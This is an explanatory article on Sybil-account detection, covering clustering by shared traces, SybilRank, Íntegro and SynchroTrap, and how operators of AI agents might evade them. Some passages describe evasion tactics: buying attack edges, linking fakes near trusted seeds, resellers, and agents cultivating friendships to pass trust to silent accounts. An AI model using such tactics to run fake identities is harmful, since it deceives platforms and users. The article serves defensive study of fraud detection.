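# Finding one operator behind many AI agents: what Sybil-account clustering can and cannot do

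## Accounts, operators and what counts as a cluster

A Sybil attack is an attempt to gain influence over an online system by posing as many separate participants. An attacker might open two hundred accounts to vote two hundred times, praise one seller from forty addresses, or fill a network of supposedly independent computers with their own machines. These false identities are called Sybil accounts, and the person or organisation that controls them and decides their purpose is their operator. The term "Sybil" comes from *Sybil*, a book-length case study of a woman with several personalities.

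Platforms often look for Sybil accounts by clustering. They record the traces each account leaves (an internet address, a payment card, a link it posted, the minute of the post), connect accounts whose traces match, and suspect that a single operator runs any densely connected group. This works best against people and simple scripts, because both repeat themselves, which AI agents need not do. An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it act over many steps, with its own instructions, memory and account. Its operator can have it write in any style, at any hour, under any biography. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a study of marketplaces full of such agents, a single agent ran several seller identities whose listings differed in content but amounted to the same fraud. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for payment controls in open agent markets, reports that ERC-8004, a standard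 for registering agents in those markets, lists Sybil manipulation among its security risks.

### Why nobody can simply count the parties

The problem is much older than AI agents. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur distinguished entities, the parties that exist on a network, from identities, the names under which they appear. A participant sees only identities. Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one party can always present several, except under assumptions about resources that no large system meets.

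Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers itself or take the word of identities it has already admitted. A useful test has to demand something that one party could not do twice at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. But the weakest honest participant has to be able to pass, so a party with ρ times the weakest one's resources can pass as ρ participants. If an old phone must pass, a server with the power of five hundred old phones can pass five hundred times. That bound holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If newcomers take it one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass under any number of names.

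Vouching makes the problem worse. If a newcomer needs q existing identities to vouch for it, an attacker who gets q identities through the test can use them to vouch for any number of fake ones. Even the weakest attacker gains if honest participants test at different times, because it can present a different identity to each group of q participants. With 10,000 honest participants and q = 100, the attacker gets 100 identities.

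To prevent Sybil attacks, all participants would need nearly equal resources and would have to test every identity simultaneously, and any identity accepted through vouching would need more vouchers than there are faulty parties in the whole system. Douceur thought these conditions could not realistically be met at scale, and his model already favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives and nobody can jam the network.

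A system can rely on an authority implicitly. For example, one that treats each internet address as one participant depends on the bodies that hand out addresses. Douceur warned that an unrelated technical change, such as a privacy feature in the then new address format, could quietly remove that support. Systems today rely on phone numbers and payment cards in the same way. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted body is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. But Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate, and in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person.

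The gap is even wider for agents. A commercial platform can issue identifiers to the agents it hosts, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents people run on their own machines have no comparable issuer. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) objects that proof of personhood, which ties an account to a unique human, doesn't carry over directly to software that its owner can copy at almost no cost.

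Douceur's result concerns what a participant can establish about strangers when they join. A platform can also observe what accounts do afterwards, sometimes for years, and can see addresses and payments that other users cannot. Clustering is inference from this information, so it can be good evidence but can also be wrong.

### Alike, coordinated, or under one operator

People who cluster accounts tend to conflate similarity, coordination and common control. Accounts coordinate if their actions depend on one another or on a shared plan. They are under common control if they have one operator, whatever they do.

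When a striker scores, thousands of fans of the same team post the same hashtag within the same minute. Their accounts are very much alike, but the fans are responding to the match and would have posted without one another. (Usage varies. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey of the field, count fans who rally to their team as spontaneous coordination with an implicit goal.)

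People in a genuine protest coordinate, but no single operator controls their accounts. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then stayed away, which inflated the expected attendance and left many seats empty. Mannocci and colleagues recount that Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against such a campaign under its rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and were not trying to mislead Facebook's users.

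Accounts can be under common control without resembling each other or working together. For example, one person might own an agent that answers customers of a bicycle shop and another that files bug reports for a software project. An operator can also make accounts behave differently on purpose. Wikipedia's policy on multiple accounts describes "good hand" and "bad hand" accounts, where an editor makes constructive edits under one name and vandalises under the other. A detector that looks for similar behaviour would place these two accounts far apart.

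Researchers have known this for some time, but their working definitions still shift between the claims. Among those that Mannocci and colleagues collected, one counts how often two accounts behaved similarly, another requires a "surprising lack of independence", and a third requires shared intent. A practical reason is that actions are visible, while actors can misrepresent themselves and hide what they want, so nearly all detection starts from actions and infers the rest. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, keep inauthentic actors and coordinated processes on separate scales, and caution that many accounts can converge on a topic just because they are responding to the same event. The inference from actions also has weaker results. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) contrasts good results in detecting coordination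 with only limited ones in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic.

### From traces to clusters

The usual method begins with a table of accounts and traces. Each row records that an account used a particular address, card, web link, time slot or phrase. Any two accounts that share a trace are then connected, which produces a network of accounts. The accounts need not have messaged or followed each other, so the method can connect them even when an operator keeps them apart. Outside researchers rarely see cards or addresses, so they mostly work with reposts, hashtags and web links.

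The next step is to weight the traces, because a shared trace may be strong evidence of coordination or no evidence at all. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) gives each trace the weight ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the trace. On a platform of 100,000 accounts, a link posted by half of them has a weight of about 1.1, and a link posted by only two has a weight of about 10.8. The method represents each account as a list of weighted counts and measures the similarity of two accounts by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 0 if they share no traces and 1 if the lists are proportional.

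Similarity still misleads, because busy accounts overlap by accident. Silva and colleagues therefore compare each pair's similarity with what chance would produce. They approximate a random shuffle of the table that keeps each account's activity and each trace's popularity unchanged, and draw 100,000 random similarities for a pair with the same activity levels. The p-value is the fraction of these that are at least as high as the observed similarity, so a small p-value means that chance would rarely produce a similarity that high. In data from a Cuban information operation, they found two pairs of accounts with nearly the same similarity, about 0.74. Chance produced a value at least that high less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair but more than 90% of the time for the busier one, a difference that a fixed similarity threshold would have missed. In the strict sense, a similarity network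 keeps only links between accounts that are more similar than chance would predict, though many published ones skip this comparison.

Then the analyst drops weak links and groups the remaining accounts, either by treating each connected set as a group or by running an algorithm that looks for sets with more links inside than out. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), a typical recent case, covers 49,333 accounts with some similarity in reposts, hashtags, web links, vocabulary or images. The study kept only the strongest 0.001% of links between accounts and removed groups with fewer than six members, which left 11 groups with 542 accounts, 1.1% of the total.

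A group that comes out of such a procedure doesn't mean anything by itself, because grouping algorithms return groups from any network, including random ones. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested this on 26 operations that platforms had already exposed, using several definitions of chance. Under one of these definitions, their theory classed the operation as undetectable in 51 of the networks they built. A search for dense groups still returned a statistically significant one in 47 of the 51, but it typically had almost no overlap with the real operation. They conclude that a dense cluster is not evidence of coordination. Nor is it evidence of a common operator, which is a stronger claim.

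### Which parts of an agent leave a trace

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus two layers of software: a harness that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and a scaffold that supplies tools and memory. Three other parts matter when looking for the operator: the persona (the written instructions that give the agent its name, history, opinions and style), the host (the machine and internet address it runs from) and the account on the platform.

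An operator can easily vary the persona and memory of each agent. A persona is a page of text, and a language model can write a thousand of them in an afternoon. Memory can start empty or with an invented past. Traits that depend on persona and memory, including vocabulary, opinions and posting hours, are therefore easy to vary too, although the operator still has to make the effort.

Changing an agent's model can be as simple as editing a line in a settings file, but models differ in price and ability, so an operator may have reason to use the same one everywhere. Even so, a shared model is weak evidence of a shared operator, because a huge number of unrelated people use the same few models. Shared software has the same problem. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, quickly became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub, so two accounts that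 run it with default settings have the same setup as many others. Agents can therefore resemble each other because they use the same supplier's product, whereas a similar resemblance between accounts written by people would have come from a shared author.

Hosts and accounts cost money. Fresh internet addresses are affordable, but customers of one cloud company share its address ranges, so grouping accounts by range again links strangers. Accounts usually cost the most, since a platform can demand a phone number or a card, and a credible history takes time to build. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, note that a fake account can easily manipulate its profile and posts but has little control over its place among genuine users, because they have to accept its requests. Ranking accounts by friendship links relies on this limit. But an operator can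 also use a reseller, which buys or fakes accounts in bulk and passes many customers' traffic through them. Addresses and cards then lead to the reseller, and unrelated customers look like a single party.

### Mistakes, and how fast they multiply

Clustering makes a false merge when it groups accounts of different operators, and a false split when it puts one operator's accounts in different clusters or in none. A false merge can get innocent people suspended, while a false split leaves part of an operation running and makes the operation look smaller than it is. Stricter thresholds reduce false merges but produce more false splits, and so do the filters that researchers apply before clustering. Silva and colleagues, for example, require a minimum amount of activity and of widely shared items. Only 124 of the 699 accounts in one Chinese operation met both requirements, so the other 575 could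 not be placed in any cluster.

Merges are hard to avoid because very few pairs of accounts share an operator. A platform with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs (100,000 × 99,999 / 2). If one operator runs 100 of those accounts, only 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2), or about one in a million, join two of that operator's accounts. A detector that finds 80% of these pairs and wrongly links only one in a million of the others would produce about 3,960 true links and about 5,000 false ones, so more than half of its links would be wrong.

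Grouping the accounts solves much of this problem. The true links all connect the same 100 accounts, each with about 79 links. The false links are spread across the whole platform, and roughly nine in ten accounts have none. The operator's cluster therefore stands out clearly, with about ten innocent accounts attached to it by a single link each.

If the error rate rises tenfold, to one pair in 100,000, there are 50,000 false links. Each link joins two accounts, so the 100,000 accounts have an average of one false link each. In a random network, clusters stay small until this average passes one, when accounts begin to merge into one giant cluster. At an average of two, about 80% of accounts belong to that cluster, and an investigator can learn almost nothing from an account's connection to the suspicious group.

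Methods already in use can run into this limit. With 100,000 random draws, the smallest p-value that Silva and colleagues can obtain from one kind of trace is about one in 100,000, the critical rate in the example. That is low enough for their own datasets, which have at most a few thousand accounts after filtering. On the larger platform, one kind of trace would not be enough, and the method would have to combine evidence from several. Silva and colleagues multiply the p-values for reposts, hashtags and web links, but they acknowledge that the products are not calibrated probabilities because the kinds of trace are not independent.

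Detection looks more promising when a test treats the group as a whole. Iannucci and colleagues score each pair of accounts by −ln p − 1, where p is the pair's p-value. This score averages zero for unconnected accounts and μ for pairs inside the operator's group. For n accounts and a group of k, they show that no test is reliable when μ is below about √(2 ln(n/k)/(k−1)), as long as the group is small, and that a fast test works for large n once μ exceeds √n/(k−1). With n = 100,000 and k = 100, the two limits are roughly 0.37 and 3.2. At 3.2, a typical p-value for two accounts in the group is around 0.015. That is far too weak to act on for any one pair, but combining the evidence from all 4,950 pairs in the group makes up for it.

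Both calculations assume that errors fall at random, which is their weakest assumption. A university's shared address, a popular agent package or a reseller links hundreds of unrelated accounts, and the resulting group looks just like an operator's. Dense groups of innocent accounts are common in real data. When Iannucci and colleagues pooled all seven of their kinds of trace, most of the accounts their main method returned were ordinary. The median share belonging to the operation was between 4% and 22%, depending on the definition of chance.

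### Scoring a detector

Researchers often report two scores for a ranking of accounts from most to least suspicious. ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random true member above a random non-member; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. To calculate average precision, researchers go down the ranking, record at each true member the share of accounts so far that are true members, and average those shares.

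ROC-AUC and average precision can differ greatly when members are rare. Suppose that on the platform above a detector ranks 900 innocent accounts first, then the operator's 100, then everybody else. Its ROC-AUC is 0.99, because the operator's accounts still rank above 99,000 of the 99,900 innocent ones. Its average precision is about 0.05, and an investigator who suspends accounts from the top of the list would suspend 900 innocent ones before reaching the first Sybil account.

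Average precision can also mislead, because random guessing scores roughly the share of true members in the test set. In the data that Silva and colleagues used for an operation from the United Arab Emirates, 2,822 of the 3,272 accounts left after filtering belonged to the operation, so guessing would score about 0.86. On the example platform it would score 0.001. Silva and colleagues' best variant reached a mean ROC-AUC of about 0.75 over nine operations, ranging from 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 on an Iranian one, where the ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the operation's.

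The labels behind such scores are uncertain too. Some studies treat every account that later disappears as fake and every survivor as real. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan call this flawed, since sophisticated fakes can last for years and real people close their accounts. The labels in Silva and colleagues' data mark individual accounts as belonging to an operation but don't record which accounts worked together. A detector could therefore put two rival operators in one cluster and still get 1.0 on both scores.

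## SybilRank on Tuenti: ranking accounts by friendship links

On a network where both sides must agree to a friendship, an operator can link its own fakes to each other as densely as it likes, but it can link them to genuine users only if those users accept. Links between fakes and genuine users, known as attack edges, should therefore be scarce. If they are, a short walk that starts at a trustworthy account and moves to a random friend at each step will rarely reach a fake.

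Several detection systems rest on this assumption. Two early ones, SybilGuard and SybilLimit, were designed for decentralised systems, where each participant has to judge strangers for itself. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues adapted the idea for a company that can see its whole friendship graph in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012). Their system, SybilRank, ranks all accounts by how much trust reaches them, so that staff know where to look first. They tried it on Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, which had 14 employees checking accounts that users had reported. Only about 5% of the accounts these employees inspected were fake.

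### Passing trust along friendships

SybilRank starts with a few seeds, which are accounts that staff have checked by hand and found genuine, and divides a fixed amount of trust among them. In every round, each account splits all its trust equally among its friends and receives a share of theirs. If T(u) is the trust of account u and deg(u) is its number of friends, the new trust of account v is the sum of T(u)/deg(u) over all of v's friends. After n rounds, an account's share of the total trust is the probability that a random walk of n steps from a random seed ends at that account. SybilRank therefore computes these probabilities without simulating any walks.

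With enough rounds, every account, fake or genuine, would hold trust in proportion to its number of friends, wherever the trust started. The number of rounds this takes is the network's mixing time. SybilRank stops much earlier, after about log n rounds for n accounts, or roughly 23 rounds on Tuenti if the logarithm is to base 2. By then, trust should have spread evenly through a well-connected population of genuine users, but little should have crossed the attack edges.

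Finally, SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends and sorts the accounts by the result. Without the division, a popular fake could outrank a genuine user with three friends. Because of the division, an operator also gains nothing by linking its fakes more densely to each other. In simulations, SybilRank's ranking became more accurate when the fakes did this.

### Ten accounts, worked by hand

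In a small example network, five genuine accounts are all friends with each other, and so are five fakes. Eva, a genuine user, has accepted a friend request from F1, a fake, creating the only attack edge. Ana is the seed and starts with 1,000 units of trust. With ten accounts, four rounds are enough, since log₂ 10 is about 3.3.

In round 1, Ana sends 250 units of trust to each of her four friends. In round 2, Eva splits her 250 among five friends, so F1 receives 50. The other fakes get their first trust in round 3, when F1 passes 10 units to each of its friends.

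| Account | Friends | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 4 ÷ friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (seed) | 4 | 0 | 237.5 | 168.8 | 178.4 | 44.6 |
| Ben, Carla, Dani (each) | 4 | 250 | 175 | 184.4 | 174.5 | 43.6 |
| Eva | 5 | 250 | 187.5 | 200.6 | 188.0 | 37.6 |
| F1 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 37.5 | 50.1 | 10.0 |
| F2 to F5 (each) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 3.8 |

All five genuine accounts rank above all five fakes, with a wide gap between Eva and F1. The fakes hold 11% of the trust. If the rounds went on forever, the fakes would hold half, and all ten accounts would end up with the same score, 23.8.

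### The guarantee

Once trust has spread evenly among genuine users, each sends about the same amount, one share, along every link. With g attack edges, the fakes can receive at most about g shares per round, or g log n shares over log n rounds. To score as well as a genuine user, a fake needs one share for each of its friends, so at least one. Therefore only on the order of g log n fakes can rank among genuine users, however many the operator creates. Cao and colleagues prove this for attack edges that attach to genuine users at random, in a network whose genuine part mixes within about log n steps.

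The older systems SybilGuard and SybilLimit have the same kind of guarantee. SybilGuard sends one long random walk from a trusted account and another from a suspect, and accepts the suspect if the two paths cross. SybilLimit uses many short walks and accepts a suspect if one of its walks ends on the same link as one of the trusted account's. It also caps how many suspects can get in through each link. In a network with n genuine accounts, SybilGuard admits on the order of √n log n fakes per attack edge, and SybilLimit on the order of log n. In a synthetic network with a million genuine accounts, SybilGuard admitted about 2,000 fakes per attack edge and SybilLimit about 10. Above roughly 15,000 attack edges, SybilGuard no longer limited the number of fakes.

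SybilRank has a bound of the same order as SybilLimit's but needs much less computation. It ranked a synthetic network of 160 million accounts in under 33 hours on 11 rented machines.

All these bounds grow with the number of attack edges. If every fake has its own attack edge, g log n is larger than the number of fakes, so the bound guarantees nothing. In practice, the ranking gets worse with even fewer attack edges. When Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 simulated fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users, 1,500 attack edges, fewer than one for every three fakes, were enough to lower the ROC-AUC to about 0.7.

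### What the inspectors found

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti's friendship graph from August 2011, which had 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion links. To choose seeds, they split the network into communities with a standard algorithm, inspected about 100 accounts spread over the large communities, and used those that passed.

Inspectors checked the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were fake. Higher in the ranking, they checked 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000. All the sampled accounts in the lowest block were fake, as were about 90% of those in the lowest four blocks combined. The estimate of about 180,000 fakes among the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts is therefore based on about 400 inspections. The 90% rate is still far higher than the 5% from user reports. Cao and colleagues estimated that staff could review the 200,000 accounts in about 570 hours, but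 would need about 10,300 hours to find as many fakes through user reports.

Above the lowest-ranked 200,000 accounts, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. The fakes higher up had befriended many real users. The 90% figure measures precision. The share of all fakes that SybilRank caught is unknown outside Tuenti, because the company kept the total number of fakes confidential.

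Cao and colleagues also made two helpful choices before the ranking. They removed links from accounts with extremely many friends, because some of these accounts were well-maintained fakes, and they left out very new users, who have few friends for innocent reasons.

SybilRank gives each account a single score, which doesn't show who runs the account. In the example above, the five fakes would have scored the same if each had a different operator. The 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts on Tuenti formed many separate clusters, which Cao and colleagues took as a sign of several unconnected attackers. That is a reasonable guess, but one operator could also have kept its clusters separate.

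### Genuine users who look like fakes

A low score means an account is poorly connected to the seeds, which can also happen to real people. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, had already shown this for SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar schemes. They built a network of two communities, each with 256 genuine accounts and few links to the other, and picked a trusted account in one of them. All four schemes ranked the trusted account's own community above the other, but otherwise ordered the accounts quite differently. An ordinary community-finding algorithm, not designed to catch fakes, did about as well as the specialised schemes.

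These schemes find the community around a trusted account. They can treat everyone outside it as suspect if the genuine users form one big community, but if there are several, they can't distinguish a remote group of real people from a group of fakes. Viswanath and colleagues tested this on eight real networks with simulated fakes attached, and accuracy fell towards chance as the division into communities became stronger (correlation −0.81).

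An attacker who knows where the trusted account is in the network can do even better by placing links near it. Viswanath and colleagues tested this on a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, moving the fakes' links closer to the trusted account while keeping the number of links fixed. The ROC-AUC fell below 0.5, which means the schemes tended to rank the fakes above the students.

SybilRank addresses this by placing seeds in every large community, an approach similar to one Viswanath and colleagues had suggested. It worked well in simulations with five communities. But someone has to find the communities and check people in each one, and a small group without a seed still ranks low. SybilRank also lost accuracy when attackers linked to accounts near the seeds, though less than its competitors did.

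### How scarce attack edges really are

In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied fake accounts that attackers had created on Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users. Of the more than 660,000 fakes that Renren had banned by early 2011, between 70% and 80% had no link to any other fake. These accounts had befriended genuine users, mostly popular ones who were less careful about whom they accepted.

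Strangers accepted only 26% of friend requests from a sample of 1,000 fake accounts, compared with 79% for genuine accounts. The fakes made up for this by sending many requests.

The largest connected group of fakes had 63,541 members. They had 134,941 links to each other and 9.8 million attack edges to genuine accounts, or about 155 genuine friends per fake. With that many attack edges, the log n bound would allow more fakes than Renren had users.

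This group would also have misled anyone looking for an operator. Yang and colleagues found that its members had befriended other fakes at random points in their sequence of friendships. An operator who wanted its fakes to support each other would have linked them first. The links probably came from attackers' software, which searched for popular users to befriend. It sometimes picked fakes that had become popular, and fakes accept almost every request. A link between two fakes on Renren could therefore mean only that two operators had bought similar marketing software. Treating the group as one operation would risk a false merge of tens of thousands of accounts.

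Tuenti differed in requiring new users to have an invitation, which favoured SybilRank. Each fake therefore had at least one link, to the account that invited it, and that account was often another fake.

*The Socialbot Network*, by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, measured in 2011 how hard it was to get attack edges on Facebook, meaning friendship links between fake and real accounts. The researchers created 102 fake accounts with attractive photographs and used software to run them for eight weeks, posting random quotations from a website. The bots first sent requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, and 19.3% accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted, and 54.6% of these said yes. The rate was about 80% among those who shared at least 11 friends with the bot. Each bot ended up with roughly 30 real users as friends.

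Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 bots, all after users had flagged them as spam. In a pilot with 15 bots that posted nothing and initially had no links to each other, it had blocked 93%. The pilot was tiny, but it suggests that even a limited imitation of ordinary activity helped bots avoid being blocked. Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that friendships on a network like Facebook are no basis for detecting Sybil accounts.

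### Predicting who will accept a stranger

If attack edges are common, a detector can try to identify them. In *Íntegro*, Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2016) observe that some users are much more likely than others to accept strangers. They train a classifier to predict which genuine users have befriended a fake ("victims"), using easily obtained data such as gender, number of friends and time since the last update. This classifier is harder to fool than one that looks for fakes directly, because attackers can make a fake's profile look however they want but don't control their victims' profiles.

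Íntegro then runs SybilRank with weighted links. If p is the higher of the two accounts' predicted chances of being a victim, the link has weight 2(1 − p), up to a maximum of 1. A link to an account with a 95% chance of being a victim has a weight of 0.1, and a link between two accounts at 50% or below has a weight of 1. Each account divides its trust among its links in proportion to their weights. The guarantee has the same form as SybilRank's, except that the total weight of the attack edges replaces their number. In one of the paper's examples, three attack edges to the same likely victim have a total weight of 0.3 instead of 3. If the classifier can't tell victims apart and gives every account 50%, every weight is 1 and Íntegro is equivalent to SybilRank.

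The prediction doesn't need to be very good. On Tuenti the classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.76. Boshmaf and colleagues ran both systems on users who were active on Tuenti one day in February 2014. Of the accounts sampled from Íntegro's lowest 20,000, 95% were fake, against 43% for SybilRank. Each figure comes from 100 inspected accounts, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The comparison was not independent, since Boshmaf and colleagues built Íntegro.

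SybilRank's 43% also matters for interpreting its first trial, which ranked a different set of accounts. In 2011 Cao and colleagues cut excess links from accounts with more than 800 friends and ranked everyone, including dormant accounts. The 2014 graph contained only active users, and many of the fakes that SybilRank missed had more than 300 friends each, while the average user had 254.

Other repairs use different hints about which links are weak. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) reduces the weight of links of accounts that have received negative feedback, such as complaints from other users. Rejecto uses rejected friend requests, which fake accounts collect in large numbers.

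Since then the field has largely moved to graph neural networks, programs trained on labelled examples to combine an account's own features with those of its neighbours. According to Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, some recent designs can handle networks where fakes link mostly to genuine users, as they did on Renren. These designs don't assume that neighbours are alike, but they need reliable labels and are trained on past fakes. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan still listed robustness against attackers who adapt as an open problem in 2025.

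### When AI agents make the friends

The Facebook bots of 2011 sent bare friend requests to strangers. An AI agent can reply to someone's posts for a few weeks, remember what the person said about a job interview, and then send the request. We can't tell from the old acceptance rates how much this would help, and users may have become warier since then. But attack edges were already cheap. In the Íntegro paper, Boshmaf and colleagues cite an underground-market price of $26 or less for 1,000 Facebook friends. At that price, the 155 friends of a typical fake in Renren's largest group would cost about $4.

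The ten-account example shows what happens to the ranking when ten attack edges, instead of one, connect the five genuine accounts to the five fakes. Each group is numbered from 1 to 5, with Ana as number 1, and each genuine user befriends the fake with the same number and the next one (user 5 befriends fakes 5 and 1). Everybody now has six friends, four in their own group and two in the other. In each round, a third of the genuine users' trust goes to the fakes, and a third of the fakes' trust comes back. Over four rounds, the genuine users' total falls from 1,000 to 667, 556, 519 and finally 506.

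After four rounds, the average score is 16.9 for genuine users and 16.5 for fakes. Ana is still first, with 18.3, but a fake is second, with 17.5. Three of the five fakes rank above two of the genuine users. The ROC-AUC drops from 1.0 to 0.68. Suspending the bottom five accounts would remove three fakes and two genuine users.

One response is to run SybilRank only on close ties, as Cao and colleagues suggest. Viswanath and colleagues point to evidence that people who accept anyone as a friend still exchange messages with only a few of their friends. Counting only close ties makes sense against fakes that fall silent once a request is accepted, but it is much weaker against agents, because a language model can sustain personal conversation. The operator has to pay for the model, and each relationship takes weeks, but not every agent needs to form one. The bound allows on the order of log n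 fakes per attack edge, so a few sociable agents could pass trust on to others that never talk to anyone.

Íntegro has a related problem, because its classifier relies on certain kinds of people accepting bare friend requests from strangers. If an agent adapts its approach to each person, cautious users may start to accept too. The classifier's predictions would then be closer to guesses, and Íntegro's guarantee would weaken towards SybilRank's. Retraining would help, but only after the platform had caught enough agents to learn whom they befriend.

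Renren's own detector, which Yang and colleagues helped to build, flagged accounts that sent more than 20 friend requests within a set period, had fewer than half accepted, and had friends who mostly didn't know each other. It didn't rely on fakes having few friendships with genuine users. With fixed thresholds, it caught 98.7% of the fakes in a test set and wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine users. An agent that befriends a few people a week, all from the same circle, would probably meet none of the three criteria, but its network would grow slowly, which limits what its operator can do quickly.

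Many agents work in places without friendship links, such as marketplaces and code repositories. A platform can build a graph from purchases, replies or follows, but these links seldom need the other side's consent. An agent can link itself to a respected seller by buying the cheapest item in the shop. Boshmaf and colleagues don't expect Íntegro to work on networks with one-way follows, such as Twitter, because random walks there spread too quickly for a short walk to stay among genuine users. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, even the graph of replies is sparse.

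Newly launched honest agents would also rank near the bottom with the fakes, because they would have few links. Tuenti could avoid this problem for new human users by leaving them out of the ranking for their first month, but an agent may finish its work in an afternoon, before it was ever ranked. Platforms of this kind do record what each account did and when, and Facebook's SynchroTrap used such records, rather than friendships, to group accounts.

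## SynchroTrap at Facebook: grouping accounts that act together

The fake accounts on Renren rarely befriended each other, but many of them worked together. Yang and colleagues found accounts that weren't friends but promoted the same spam blogs, with similar content and at similar times, and concluded that a single attacker controlled them. An operator can easily keep its accounts from befriending each other, but they have to act to be useful, and the platform records what they do.

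Friendship links are also little help in detecting hijacked accounts. An account whose password has been stolen still has its owner's real friendships, so SybilRank would probably rank it as genuine.

By 2013 Facebook was running a detector that used lockstep behaviour rather than friendships, looking for several accounts that did the same things to the same targets at about the same times.

### CopyCatch and bought likes

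*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes this first detector, which examined likes on Facebook Pages. A user can like a Page only once, so anyone who sells a Page 1,000 likes needs 1,000 accounts. Facebook's other defences made accounts hard to get, so sellers reused them for many customers.

CopyCatch searches for groups of at least n users who all liked the same m Pages, with the likes on each Page falling inside one time window. Each Page has its own window, so a group that liked one Page together in January and another in July still counts. Waiting between orders therefore doesn't help the seller avoid detection. A looser version also includes users who skipped a few of the Pages.

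Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect with limits of 20 users, five Pages and one week, since Facebook keeps the real limits secret. Suppose a seller has 1,000 accounts and 100 customers, and serves each customer in turn with as many accounts as possible. All 1,000 accounts can like the first four Pages, but only 19 can like each later Page in the same week, so the seller delivers 5,824 likes instead of 100,000. A better allocation could deliver more, but finding the best one is an extension of a graph theory problem that dates from 1951 and was still unsolved in 2013.

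Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters from February 2013 and found deceit behind all of them. Only five consisted of fake accounts. Another 13 came from malicious browser extensions, and the last four from other malware, stolen passwords and social engineering. So in most of these clusters, the accounts belonged to different people whose likes somebody else was directing.

### How SynchroTrap compares two accounts

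CopyCatch depended on actions that a user can perform only once. SynchroTrap extended the idea to actions that users repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Qiang Cao, who had also led the work on SybilRank, built it with colleagues at Duke University and Facebook. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes the system in detail.

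SynchroTrap reduces each action to an account, a time and a "constraint". The constraint is either the target of the action, such as a Page or an Instagram account, or the IP address it came from. Two actions by different accounts match if they have exactly the same constraint and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. In one spam campaign for diet pills, 450 accounts uploaded photos from a handful of IP addresses and switched between them over the week, so their uploads matched repeatedly.

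The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by their total number of actions, counting each matched pair once. If the accounts performed a and b actions, of which k matched, this is k/(a + b − k), known as the Jaccard similarity, which ranges from 0 to 1. For logins and uploads, SynchroTrap can calculate it separately for each address. For likes, follows and app installations, it combines all targets, because the similarity for a single target can only be 0 or 1.

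SynchroTrap groups accounts using single-linkage hierarchical clustering. Every account starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters that contain the most similar pair of accounts. Stopping at a chosen similarity produces the same clusters as deleting all weaker links and grouping the accounts that remain connected, but the second method is much faster to compute. The drawback is that a single link can merge two clusters. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together, even if A and C never did anything alike.

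Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, too many to compare every pair. SynchroTrap only had to compare accounts that shared a target or an address, because actions could not match without one in common. A few addresses still had more than 100,000 users a day, so it also had to split their records into short overlapping periods.

### What it caught in a month

Cao and colleagues evaluated SynchroTrap's results for August 2013, when it ran on five activities. Facebook's security team inspected random samples of the accounts SynchroTrap flagged.

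| Activity | What had to match, besides time | Clusters | Accounts | Malicious, in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | Account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| App installations | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Photo uploads | Internet address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logins | Internet address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook had not previously detected about 1.9 million of the roughly 2.2 million accounts, although it had no earlier dedicated detector for app installations or photo uploads to compare with. SybilRank would have missed many of them. Only about 40% of those caught through logins, and about 15% of those caught through each of the other Facebook activities, were at the very bottom of its ranking, where the most suspicious accounts belong. Others ranked in the middle or near the top.

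The high precision is partly due to SynchroTrap discarding small clusters. It did this because the security team had found that almost all accounts in clusters of more than 200 were malicious. An operator with a few dozen accounts would therefore not appear in these results. Nobody knows what share of all malicious accounts SynchroTrap caught.

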